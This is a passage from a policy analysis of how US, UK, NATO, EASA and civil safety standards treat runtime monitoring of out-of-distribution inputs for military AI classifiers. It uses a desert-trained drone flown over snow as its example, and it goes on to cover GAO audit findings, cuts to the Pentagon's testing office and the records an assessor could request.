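Hazard analysis also tends to be better at explaining accidents than at predicting them. The guidebook's example is an analysis, done after the fact, of two accidents involving Cruise's self-driving cars, one of which dragged a pedestrian. The analysis found failures in design, maintenance, testing and oversight, including a lack of testing across the full range of operating conditions.

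The argument is weakest for the unarmed aircraft. Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover it, so the directive's requirement to follow MIL-STD-882E doesn't apply. If the aircraft's program uses the standard anyway, engineers may rate the classifier as low risk because it only gives information to an analyst, who is supposed to catch its mistakes. However, nothing on the display warns the analyst of those mistakes.

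Safety engineering does not require a monitor, so whether a system gets one depends on how careful the team is. A program office can reduce that dependence by listing "input unlike the training data" as a hazard from the start, separately from specific causes such as snow. If the program then leaves the monitor out, a named official has to accept the risk in writing.

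## Checking NATO, allied and civil standards

Outside the US Defense Department, the most exact requirement for a system to monitor its own inputs comes from the civil aviation regulator EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. It asks designers to build AI-based systems that can check whether their inputs are still within the conditions in which they perform reliably. But this is guidance, and EASA does not regulate military aircraft. The closest military equivalent is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. It requires project teams to show that an AI system behaves safely on inputs from outside its domain of use, and it covers both versions of the example aircraft.

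### NATO's certification standard

NATO's governability principle does not specify whether an AI application must detect unintended consequences itself or only allow someone else to detect them. A certification standard would be the natural place to settle this, and NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on one on 7 February 2023. NATO calls the Board, which dates from 2022, the focal point for its efforts to govern the responsible development and use of AI. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023), the standard was meant to be user-friendly, include quality controls, and help companies and institutions check that new AI projects comply with international law and NATO's values. The Board was due to finish it by the end of 2023.

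The Board missed that date. In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that the Board "is developing" the standard, along with best practice for managing risk, and there is no public sign that the Board has finished it.

NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 doesn't fill the gap. It lists "a growing range of standards, assessment templates, review processes, and other tools" among the outcomes NATO wants, but a program office can't test an aircraft against tools NATO hopes to have. The strategy names governability as one of six principles without explaining it. The monitoring it mentions is of the alliance's AI technologies and of technology trends, not of a system's inputs.

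The strategy's most relevant passage is about test centres. Allied facilities need to be able to determine whether an AI application can be used safely and in accordance with the principles, and they can test it under a variety of operational conditions. A test centre could try the desert classifier in snow and would find that it fails. But the strategy doesn't address whether the aircraft would detect snow in flight.

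So NATO answers none of the five questions. Suppliers can't obtain a NATO standard to build to, and allied program offices have to turn to their own countries' rules. NATO expected this to some extent, since its 2021 reliability principle relied on "established NATO and/or national certification procedures".

### What Britain requires outside a system's intended conditions

JSP 936 applies to Ministry of Defence projects that include AI, with exceptions such as search engines and low-risk office tools. Its first example of software in scope is object detection and recognition for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. A British version of the unarmed aircraft would therefore have to comply, although the American directive on autonomous weapons excludes unarmed aircraft. The examples also include logistics planning, so an agent that drafts supply orders would probably be covered.

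The document uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice. These are the compulsory ones that bear on the snow flight:

| Paragraph | What the ministry requires | How the aircraft could fall short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75 | Define the operating context and communicate it to operators and risk owners | Nobody tells the unit that every training image showed desert |
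| 78 | Define and demonstrate an appropriate response to "reasonably expected inputs" outside the intended design | Nobody has decided what the software should do over snow |
| 91 | Take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until a review | Nobody notices the misbehaviour |
| 171 | Demonstrate safe behaviour on inputs outside the operational design domain | The classifier labels a snow groomer "truck" |
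| 179 | Monitor the operational environment at a "contextually appropriate rate" to ensure that the system stays within its domain | An office compares images once a month |
| 209 | Assure behaviour where the system may reasonably be expected to leave its domain, including because of an adversary | Testers try snow but no disguised vehicles |

Only paragraph 179 mentions monitoring, and like the American principle, it doesn't specify who or what monitors. A weather officer who grounds the aircraft when snow is forecast could satisfy it.

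Paragraph 171 is more demanding, even though it doesn't mention monitoring. It concerns the behaviour "of the AI" on inputs outside the domain, and an ordinary classifier can only pick a category. For the armed aircraft, labelling a snow groomer as a "truck" is unsafe unless something downstream stops the attack. The team could add a novelty detector that withholds the label, or have an operator identify every target from raw video and argue that the label no longer matters. JSP 936 allows that argument, because it accepts that some systems can tolerate wrong outputs if the overall outcome is acceptable. But the team would have to demonstrate that the outcome is acceptable, and the earlier time budget shows how hard that could be.

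The US presidential memorandum of June 2026 defines a robust system as one that maintains its level of performance outside its intended conditions. Britain's JSP 936 defines it as one that can handle inputs from outside its intended design "and respond appropriately". A classifier that withholds its label over snow has stopped performing, but it may well have responded appropriately. A good monitor therefore makes a system more robust under the British definition, while its flags could count as failures under the American one.

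The snow groomer in the desert is harder to classify. A team could say that it was not a reasonably expected input, so paragraph 78 would not cover it. The UK Ministry of Defence concedes that probably nobody can identify all possible inputs outside the design. Paragraph 171 is not limited to reasonably expected inputs, but no test can cover every strange vehicle. A reviewer could reasonably ask for a demonstration on several kinds of vehicle that the developers did not choose.

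JSP 936 sets no detection rate or time limit, but it requires each project to set performance targets for its AI components and to show that they meet those targets, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. A novelty detector is usually a trained model, so it is arguably an AI component that needs its own target. If so, a British team that installs one has to give a number for its performance, not just describe it as "robust".

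These requirements are also less binding than "must" suggests, because teams may tailor them where they can't comply, provided they assess and manage the extra risk. The cover note calls JSP 936 "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. A team that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. This approach is realistic, since published detectors perform poorly on objects that resemble familiar ones, but it also means that an aircraft could enter service without a working monitor and with a plan to add one.

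The ministry does have a chain of people to hold responsible. Each of its main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and send a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to one of the ministry's top civil servants. The ministry's AI policy unit gives special attention to AI used in weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2025 report on the senior officers' work is titled *Laying the Groundwork*, which suggests that the work was still at an early stage. The law firm Burges Salmon recommends the AI Practitioner's Handbook, from Britain's Defence AI Centre, to suppliers as an indication of how the ministry expects them to design AI and provide evidence for it.

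The version of JSP 936 described here is dated November 2024. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years, so anyone applying it should check for a newer version.

### The REAIM texts

The *Blueprint for Action* from the 2024 international summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul calls for appropriate safeguards to reduce the risk of malfunctions and unintended consequences. This call is close to the one in the November 2023 political declaration and has the same weakness, because a government could satisfy it with safeguards other than a monitor.

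The next summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Neither the United States, which had endorsed the Blueprint, nor China endorsed the new text. Both texts are non-binding, so even a precise sentence on detection could not have obliged a program office to do anything.

### The aviation regulator's monitoring objective

EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper consists of numbered objectives for an "applicant", the company seeking approval. Objective EXP-05 is that an AI-based system should be able to "monitor that its inputs are within the specified ODD boundaries", where ODD means operational design domain, or domain of use. This is the most precise statement of runtime self-monitoring in the documents examined so far.

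The word "its" removes the ambiguity in the Pentagon's 2020 sentence by making clear that the system has the ability and that it monitors its own inputs. A developer couldn't satisfy this wording with a monitor that only rejects implausible results, or with an analyst who reviews samples of labels.

The machine-learning component's performance must also be "guaranteed" within those boundaries, which ties the monitor to the test evidence. If the tests covered only desert in summer, the applicant can't draw the boundary around "vehicle labelling" in general, though a program office could under the Pentagon's promise of well-defined "uses".

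EASA wants the monitor to check both the range and the distribution of inputs. Suppose that during the training flights the air temperature ranged from 5 to 45°C and the sun stood between 10 and 80 degrees above the horizon. Whenever the sun was above 60 degrees, the temperature was over 30°C. Now the aircraft flies with the sun at 70 degrees and the temperature at 8°C. A range check would pass both values, but a distribution check would flag the combination because it never occurred in training. The aircraft may have crossed into high mountains, where the ground looks different.

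Six other objectives turn this check into a working arrangement:

- The system should indicate how confident it is in its output, based on measurements or on a calculation of uncertainty (EXP-04).
- It should monitor whether its outputs stay within the specified performance boundaries, and whether its confidence stays at the specified level (EXP-06 and EXP-07).
- The results of all this monitoring should be recorded (EXP-08).
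- Users should have training and instructions for handling what the monitors report (EXP-18).
- Users should receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to take corrective action (EXP-19).

Over snow, the first two might not help, because the classifier can assign an ordinary label with 83% confidence. It therefore matters that input monitoring is a separate objective, which a developer can't replace with a confidence display. The 2021 Hicks memo would allow that replacement.

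EASA also treats drift separately. Its paper gives drift in the input distribution as an example of what the applicant evaluates from recorded data, as part of a continuing safety assessment that supplements the monitor in the system. The US operational test manual doesn't make this distinction.

The objective still has a gap, which the snow groomer illustrates. If the groomer is parked in the desert at noon in July, the temperature, sun, place and season are all within the domain. Whether the groomer itself is outside depends on how the applicant has defined the domain. If the definition lists only sensors, weather and terrain, the monitor has nothing to flag. If it also lists the vehicle types the classifier knows, and specifies that everything else is outside, the monitor must recognise unfamiliar vehicles. The first kind of monitor is fairly easy to build and the second is not, so an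 applicant has a motive to choose the shorter list. A reviewer should therefore read the definition of the domain before the description of the monitor.

EXP-05 sets no detection rate, false flag rate or time limit. The agency expects the confidence objective to be met by computing a level of confidence, but it leaves open how to meet the input objective. EXP-19 leaves corrective action to the user. This is sensible for an airliner with two pilots, but the operator of the armed aircraft has too little time to act, so a program office would have to add an automatic response.

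### How far the aviation rules have got

*CoDANN II*, a 2021 study by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops machine learning for aircraft, already had sections on out-of-distribution detection and runtime monitoring, including for a system that spots other aircraft by camera. But a concept paper is guidance, and turning it into rules is slow.

On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. It responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA intends it as a framework that could later extend to other areas of aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to the regulations of each aviation domain. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still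 described the specifications as proposed.

In June 2026 EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. The second issue covers AI that assists people or works alongside them. The third adds "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). An armed aircraft that has lost its radio link is in that situation, so a program office borrowing from the concept paper should start with the third issue once it is final.

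EASA's September paper also bears on who has to do the detecting. In it, EASA wrote that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggested that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. A defense reviewer could ask the same question about any program that relies on its operator to notice the snow.

Industry is writing its own standard. A joint committee of SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation standards, has worked on it since 2019 under the numbers ARP6983 and ED-324. Aviation companies would use it to show regulators that they have developed a machine-learning system properly. The first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target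 for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting information and use cases to follow in mid-2027.

The new standard's first issue will cover crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change after deployment. The vehicle classifier fits that description, but the severity limit is a bigger obstacle. Civil aviation grades software from level A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to level E, for those with no effect on safety. A developer may not use the standard for anything above level C, where a failure is serious but shouldn't kill anyone. Labelling vehicles might qualify on the unarmed aircraft but, on any reasonable analogy, could not on the armed one, where a wrong label can kill the driver of a snow groomer.

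The civil industry's experts don't yet consider their methods good enough for machine learning in the most dangerous functions, while Directive 3000.09 allows machine learning in weapons after testing and senior review. A defender of the directive could fairly reply that military programs accept risks that airlines can't, and that the alternative to an AI-guided weapon may be a less accurate one. But the weapon would still need its own evidence, because a civil certificate would not cover it.

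### Standards for drones, cars and AI in general

Several published civil standards cover parts of the same problem. ASTM F3269 covers runtime assurance for aircraft. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 cover road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers autonomous products such as driverless cars. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework applies to all kinds of AI. These documents bind a military program only if a contract or regulation requires it to follow them.

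| Standard | Edition | What it offers | What the user still has to supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASTM F3269 | 2021 | An architecture in which a monitor can take control from a complex function and give it to a safer one | A way for the monitor to recognise unfamiliar images |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | A process for hazards that arise when nothing has broken, because the design can't cope with a situation | Detection rates and acceptable levels of risk |
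| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | An extension of road-vehicle safety methods to AI | The choice of monitor and its targets |
| UL 4600 | 2023 | A safety case, including what happens when the product leaves its domain of use | Pass or fail criteria |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 2023 | Mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate a system whose results don't match its intended use | Almost everything specific |

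ISO 21448 offers the best way to think about the snow groomer. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Snow is a known hazard that developers can design for, but the groomer is an unknown one until somebody thinks of it. Their job is to make the group of unknown hazards as small as they can by searching for new situations in tests and learning from vehicles in use. This is more realistic than a requirement to recognise everything unfamiliar. But it relies on finding the groomer before the aircraft attacks one, and a car maker with thousands of vehicles on ordinary roads will discover unusual situations much faster than a unit with six aircraft over a battlefield.

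ISO/PAS 8800 is newer and is a publicly available specification (PAS), which goes through a lighter approval process than a full ISO standard. It has attracted attention outside the car industry. *Characterisation of AI*, published by Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, includes it in an overview of current international standards.

Unlike the other standards, UL 4600 requires the developer to argue that the product is acceptably safe and to support each claim with evidence. The argument must also address departures from the domain of use, so a team could not ignore them. This approach would suit a defense program whose conditions no standard-writer could anticipate. But the quality of the result depends on the assessor, since a team could argue that its aircraft will never leave the desert.

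The disengagement clause in NIST's voluntary framework resembles the second half of the governability principle, and adds that someone must be assigned the responsibility and understand it. Elsewhere in the framework, NIST recommends evidence that a system can fail safely, particularly beyond its "knowledge limits", and lists real-time monitoring among the things safety measures should reflect. The framework therefore contains the elements of a self-monitoring requirement, but they are spread over separate clauses, none of which includes numbers.

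### Whether a defense program could borrow the aviation objective

No law prevents a program office from adopting the objective, but it would be doing so by choice, because the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes and EU aviation law excludes aircraft on military missions. If a supplier also sells its vehicle classifier to a civilian police force, the AI Act exemption doesn't cover that use. Complying with the AI Act would not produce a self-monitoring aircraft anyway, because under its article on human oversight, people are expected to watch high-risk systems for anomalies and be able to stop them.

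Under the UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, programs should adopt civil standards where possible and then address the "military delta", the difference between civil and military needs. A program that buys a civilian robot or drone containing AI must identify how the military domain of use differs from the civilian one and test how far performance drops.

With small changes, the program office could use the wording of EXP-05 in its contract. It would replace "should" with "shall", list the vehicle types in the domain of use, and add the detection rate, false flag rate and one-second limit from the sample requirement. It could keep the objectives on outputs, confidence and user training almost as they are. The armed aircraft would also need an automatic hold on its weapon. With those additions, the contract would cover all five questions, which no published standard does.

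An aircraft maker takes such an objective seriously because its regulator is independent and can refuse approval. The Defense Department reviews its own weapons and has no such regulator. The nearest substitute would be independent testers with the power to block delivery.

Adversaries weaken the evidence that a civil test provides. The sample requirement's 59 trials can support a detection rate of 95% in civil use because the monitor will encounter vehicles like those in the trials, and nobody picks vehicles to defeat it. An enemy who discovers one disguise that gets past the monitor will put it on every truck, and the detection rate against that enemy may fall close to zero while the certified figure stays at 95%. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the first issue of the new industry standard does not cover security, so a military program would have to add its own test against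 adversaries. It could hire a team to look for disguises that work and report the worst result alongside the average.

Secrecy causes a more awkward conflict over the flight recorder. To help accident investigators, EASA expects airborne systems to record their inputs and outputs in crash-resistant, non-volatile memory, and it suggests a means of locating that memory in the wreckage. If the armed aircraft came down in enemy territory, those features could help the enemy recover a record of which vehicles the classifier recognised and which ones the monitor flagged, and use it to design better disguises. The program could encrypt the memory or transmit the record home during the flight, but it would probably leave out the locator beacon. Secrecy also slows learning between programs. Under JSP 936, a model developed with classified data is at least as highly classified as the data, so one unit's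 discovery that groomers look like trucks may never reach another country's developers.

Unpredictable settings are the hardest part. When a monitor detects that a civil drone has left its domain, the operator can land it and wait for better weather. But the unit that has moved north can't wait for the snow to melt, and its monitor will flag nearly every vehicle, every day. Those flags are correct but give the operator no new information. The commander must then choose between an aircraft that labels nothing and one with its monitor switched off, and may overrate the second option in a battle.

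JSP 936 at least requires teams to consider carefully beforehand whether a system that has left its domain should "fail safe" (stop safely) or "fail operational" (keep working in some form). The unarmed aircraft could keep working by marking vehicles without naming them, and the armed one by attacking only targets that the operator has identified from video. The program office would need to test those modes in snow before the unit moved, and start collecting snow images for a new classifier on the day the unit got its orders.

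## Checking whether systems are monitored in practice

No published standard requires a US program office to install a novelty detector, so the desert aircraft will have one only if someone on the program decides to include it. The October 2026 report by GAO, the congressional audit office, provides some of the little public evidence on how such programs are run. Three of the ten officials GAO surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their AI system after deployment.

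### What the auditors asked

The audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), GAO surveyed the department's five military services, three defense agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, and each reported on one AI project. The projects included AI agents and automatic target recognition, which the armed aircraft performs. GAO also spoke to officials at the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) and used its records.

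EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) dates the survey to the summer of 2025 and gives these results:

| What GAO asked about | Answers for the ten projects |
| --- | --- |
| Risks in operational use | Six offices had identified some, four had not |
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets of 2021 | Four officials said their project had none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven said yes, three didn't know |
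| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up |

The six offices that had identified risks may be the better-run ones. Software that picks out targets always carries some risk in operation, so an office that has found none may not have looked yet. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that some of the projects were at an early stage, so they may not have identified their risks or written their requirements yet. Czyz also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and not a department instruction, so the four projects without matching requirements weren't necessarily breaking a rule.

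The answers on monitoring don't establish whether the systems monitor themselves. The question was about a system's outputs, which look normal over snow, and it didn't specify who does the monitoring. An official whose staff review a weekly sample of labels could truthfully answer yes, so all seven systems could lack a novelty detector. One of the other three could have a detector that the official hadn't heard about, since "don't know" doesn't rule one out.

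### What ten projects can show

CDAO officials counted 378 AI projects across the department in February 2026 and thought the real total was probably higher. GAO warned that its ten cases don't show how common any of these answers is. If the ten had been a random sample, three out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65% for the department-wide share. The actual uncertainty is larger because the sample was one project from each organisation, not a random draw.

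The sample is small, but it shows that in at least three projects, the responding official still did not know in the summer of 2025 whether anyone would monitor the system's outputs. That uncertainty is reasonable in the first month of a project but worrying if it lasts until the final month.

Two of the written responses describe obstacles a program office could face in building a monitor. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available on its classified systems. The Air Force reported that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. If the vendor won't disclose what the training images showed, the program office can't tell a commander that they all showed desert, and can't compare new images with them. It could still calibrate a separate monitor on images from its own tests. That monitor would flag conditions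 the government hadn't tested, which for a weapon is arguably the more useful warning.

### The office that is supposed to help

Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Oliverio also reports that 29 of the 64 lines of effort (45%) in the department's 2022 implementation plan, the Pathway, were incomplete in April 2026, after nearly four years.

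The number of unfinished tasks is a poor measure of how well the department monitors its systems. One of the first tasks finished, according to GAO, was for each part of the department to designate or hire a Responsible AI lead. Finishing the other 29 wouldn't put a detector on the aircraft unless one of those tasks led to a requirement for it. The Pathway leaves implementation to the services and agencies, so the division doesn't have to inspect every project. The empty posts still matter more directly than the unfinished tasks, because they leave a program office that wants advice on thresholds with few people to ask. Officials told GAO that more access to expertise would help them.

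The services could have learned from each other through the Responsible AI Working Council, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, four parts of the department ran into problems that they thought collaboration would have eased. The Air Force, for example, had trouble finding out about other organisations' practices while it built its own oversight structure. The council has resumed meeting, but it has no charter, and GAO thinks it could stop again.

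GAO recommended a charter and action on the division's staffing. The department agreed to both but had carried out neither by 22 October. Its officials had already told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the CDAO was being reorganised. In August 2025 the department had moved the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering. Directive 3000.09 requires these two offices to write testable requirements for the ethical principles, and the under secretary now heads both. This might make the requirements easier to finish, but it also means the two offices are less independent of each other.

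Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Oliverio that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". Daniels's point is hard to dispute for the desert classifier. If a commander doesn't know that the classifier's labels are worthless over snow, the aircraft is ineffective even if it was delivered quickly.

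### Cuts at the operational test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) gives Congress and the Secretary an independent view of whether weapons work in realistic use. The services run the tests, and the director's office assesses their plans and results. The office is therefore one of the few outside the program that could notice when a test plan leaves out a condition such as snow.

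On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, and ended its contractor support. His memo cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", and he expected to save $300 million a year. Accounts of the size of the cut differ in what they count. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office had 94 people, 82 of them civilians, so the order roughly halved it. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) uses GAO's count, in which civilian positions fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30.

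The office has since regained some positions. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 45 civilian positions in January 2026, with most of the new ones in space and cyber. Air warfare, the area most relevant to the armed aircraft, had 14 positions before the order, 4 just after it and 6 in January. The reorganisation also abolished a directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

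The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Reduced scrutiny doesn't explain the whole drop, because some programs had finished testing and others had been merged or cancelled. The office's coverage of the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for fielding new equipment, may be more telling. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, and its staff worried that the services could use the route to avoid operational testing. An AI program on a tight schedule could well be fielded this way.

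Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging". The opening statement at a July 2025 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2025) defended them on the grounds that the office had become an "excessive bureaucratic obstacle" and needed to return to its statutory purpose. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), a former senior defense official argued that a smaller office was unlikely to make equipment less safe because the services have robust testing organisations of their own. The official said that weaker test standards would be a more serious concern, but that the order didn't seem to change those.

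This is a fair point about weapons in general, but it is weaker for novelty detection, because the standards there set no detection rate and a lot depends on whether an individual reviewer asks about it. The remaining reviewers told GAO that they each had more programs, sometimes in fields they didn't know. These reviewers have an interest in a bigger office. GAO reported a higher risk of undocumented shortfalls, but no case in which troops had received a faulty weapon because of the cuts.

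Congress has pushed back against the cuts. A letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) cites a provision of the fiscal 2026 defense act that requires the department to request enough money for the testing office to do its job. The letter objects that the department provided no analysis to justify the cuts. Congress had also asked for a report on their effects within 60 days of passing an appropriations act, but had not received it by May 2026. The testing office now has a Senate-confirmed director, Amy Henninger, and has been reviewing its workload.

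The office also became harder to check from outside at the end of July 2026, when it took its unclassified annual reports off its public website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). According to a Bloomberg story relayed by the Russian outlet Vesti, the department's reason was that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American vulnerabilities (Telyashev, 2026, *Пентагон удалил рассекреченные данные о военных испытаниях за 25 лет*). The concern has some merit, because a published list of the vehicles a monitor misses would show adversaries how to disguise trucks. But the department could already classify such details and publish the rest. The watchdog group POGO (2026) has put copies of the withdrawn reports online.

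### Evidence of detectors on military machines

Prototypes have carried roughly the right kind of monitor. In DARPA's Assured Autonomy trials, the Boeing aircraft stopped when its monitor detected a blocked camera, and Vanderbilt University tested its autoencoders on an underwater vehicle. The autoencoders are the closest of these monitors to a novelty detector for images. But these were demonstrations rather than deployments, and they have no published error rates.

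The Air Force has fielded an automatic monitor that can take control from a pilot, the F-16's ground-collision system, but that monitor does not need to recognise unfamiliar images. Rainey and colleagues tested a radar-image detector for Navy and Air Force laboratories that does detect unfamiliar input, but they used collections of images and did not test it aboard an aircraft.

The public record supports the claim that military prototypes can carry such monitors, but it doesn't establish how many fielded systems do. A program could have a good reason to keep its detector secret, so an outsider can't conclude much from not having heard of one. Convincing evidence would be a contract that specifies a detector, or a test report that gives both error rates for the fielded version.

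### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor with access to the program doesn't have to guess. These five kinds of record would show whether the aircraft has a working monitor:

| Record | What it should contain | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated domain of use | Sensors, terrain, seasons and vehicle types, with the number of training and test images for each | The domain is just "vehicle labelling" |
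| Threshold record | The current setting, who approved it, the images used to set it, and both error rates at that setting | A detection rate with no false flag rate |
| Flag log | Every flag with its time, place, image, score and response, plus the number of vehicles checked | No flags at all |
| Disengagement drills | The time from first image to safe response, including runs with the radio link cut | Only demonstrations that the crew expected |
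| Retesting rules | The changes that require a new test, and the result of the latest one | A new classifier with the old threshold |

The stated domain is most useful when the assessor compares it with the flight records. If the domain is summer desert and the aircraft flew in the mountains in January, the assessor can check the flag log to see whether the monitor flagged those flights. If the program can't state the domain because the vendor won't describe the training data, the assessor has already found a serious problem.

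An empty flag log is usually a bad sign. With the earlier figures of 2,000 familiar vehicles a day and a 1% false flag rate, the unarmed aircraft's log should contain about 20 flags a day. If the flags are independent, the chance of a day with none is $0.99^{2000}$, or about two in a billion, so an empty log probably means that someone has switched the monitor off or raised the threshold. Testing the monitor before each flight with an image known to be unfamiliar, and logging the result, would catch this sooner.

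Someone has to check a random sample of the vehicles the monitor didn't flag, because the log can't show what it missed. If an analyst checks 299 of them and finds no unfamiliar vehicles, the assessor can be 95% confident that less than 1% of unflagged vehicles are unfamiliar. At 2,000 vehicles a day, there could still be almost 20 misses daily, so the armed aircraft would need a much larger sample.

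Drills have to be repeated many times to show that a response is reliable. A response that works 80% of the time will succeed in three drills in a row about half the time ($0.8^3 = 0.51$). As with detection rates, showing 90% reliability at 95% confidence takes 29 successes without a failure. Some drills should include a crashed monitor, which should hold the weapon just as a flag does.

If the program relies on the operator instead of a detector, the assessor should ask for the same evidence about the operator. Testers could replay footage of snow without warning during an ordinary shift, and record how many operators report that the labels have become unreliable and how long they take. For the armed aircraft, a report made after the strike counts as a miss. The assessor should also ask which official accepted, in writing, the risk of flying without a detector.

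Retesting rules are especially important because Directive 3000.09 encourages rapid retraining. Retraining changes the classifier's features, so if the detector relies on them, the false flag rate at a threshold set for the old classifier is no longer known. A detector whose reference images all show sand will also keep flagging snow after the classifier has learned to handle it. If developers add snow images to the reference set to stop this, testers have to check that the detector still flags a groomer parked on snow.
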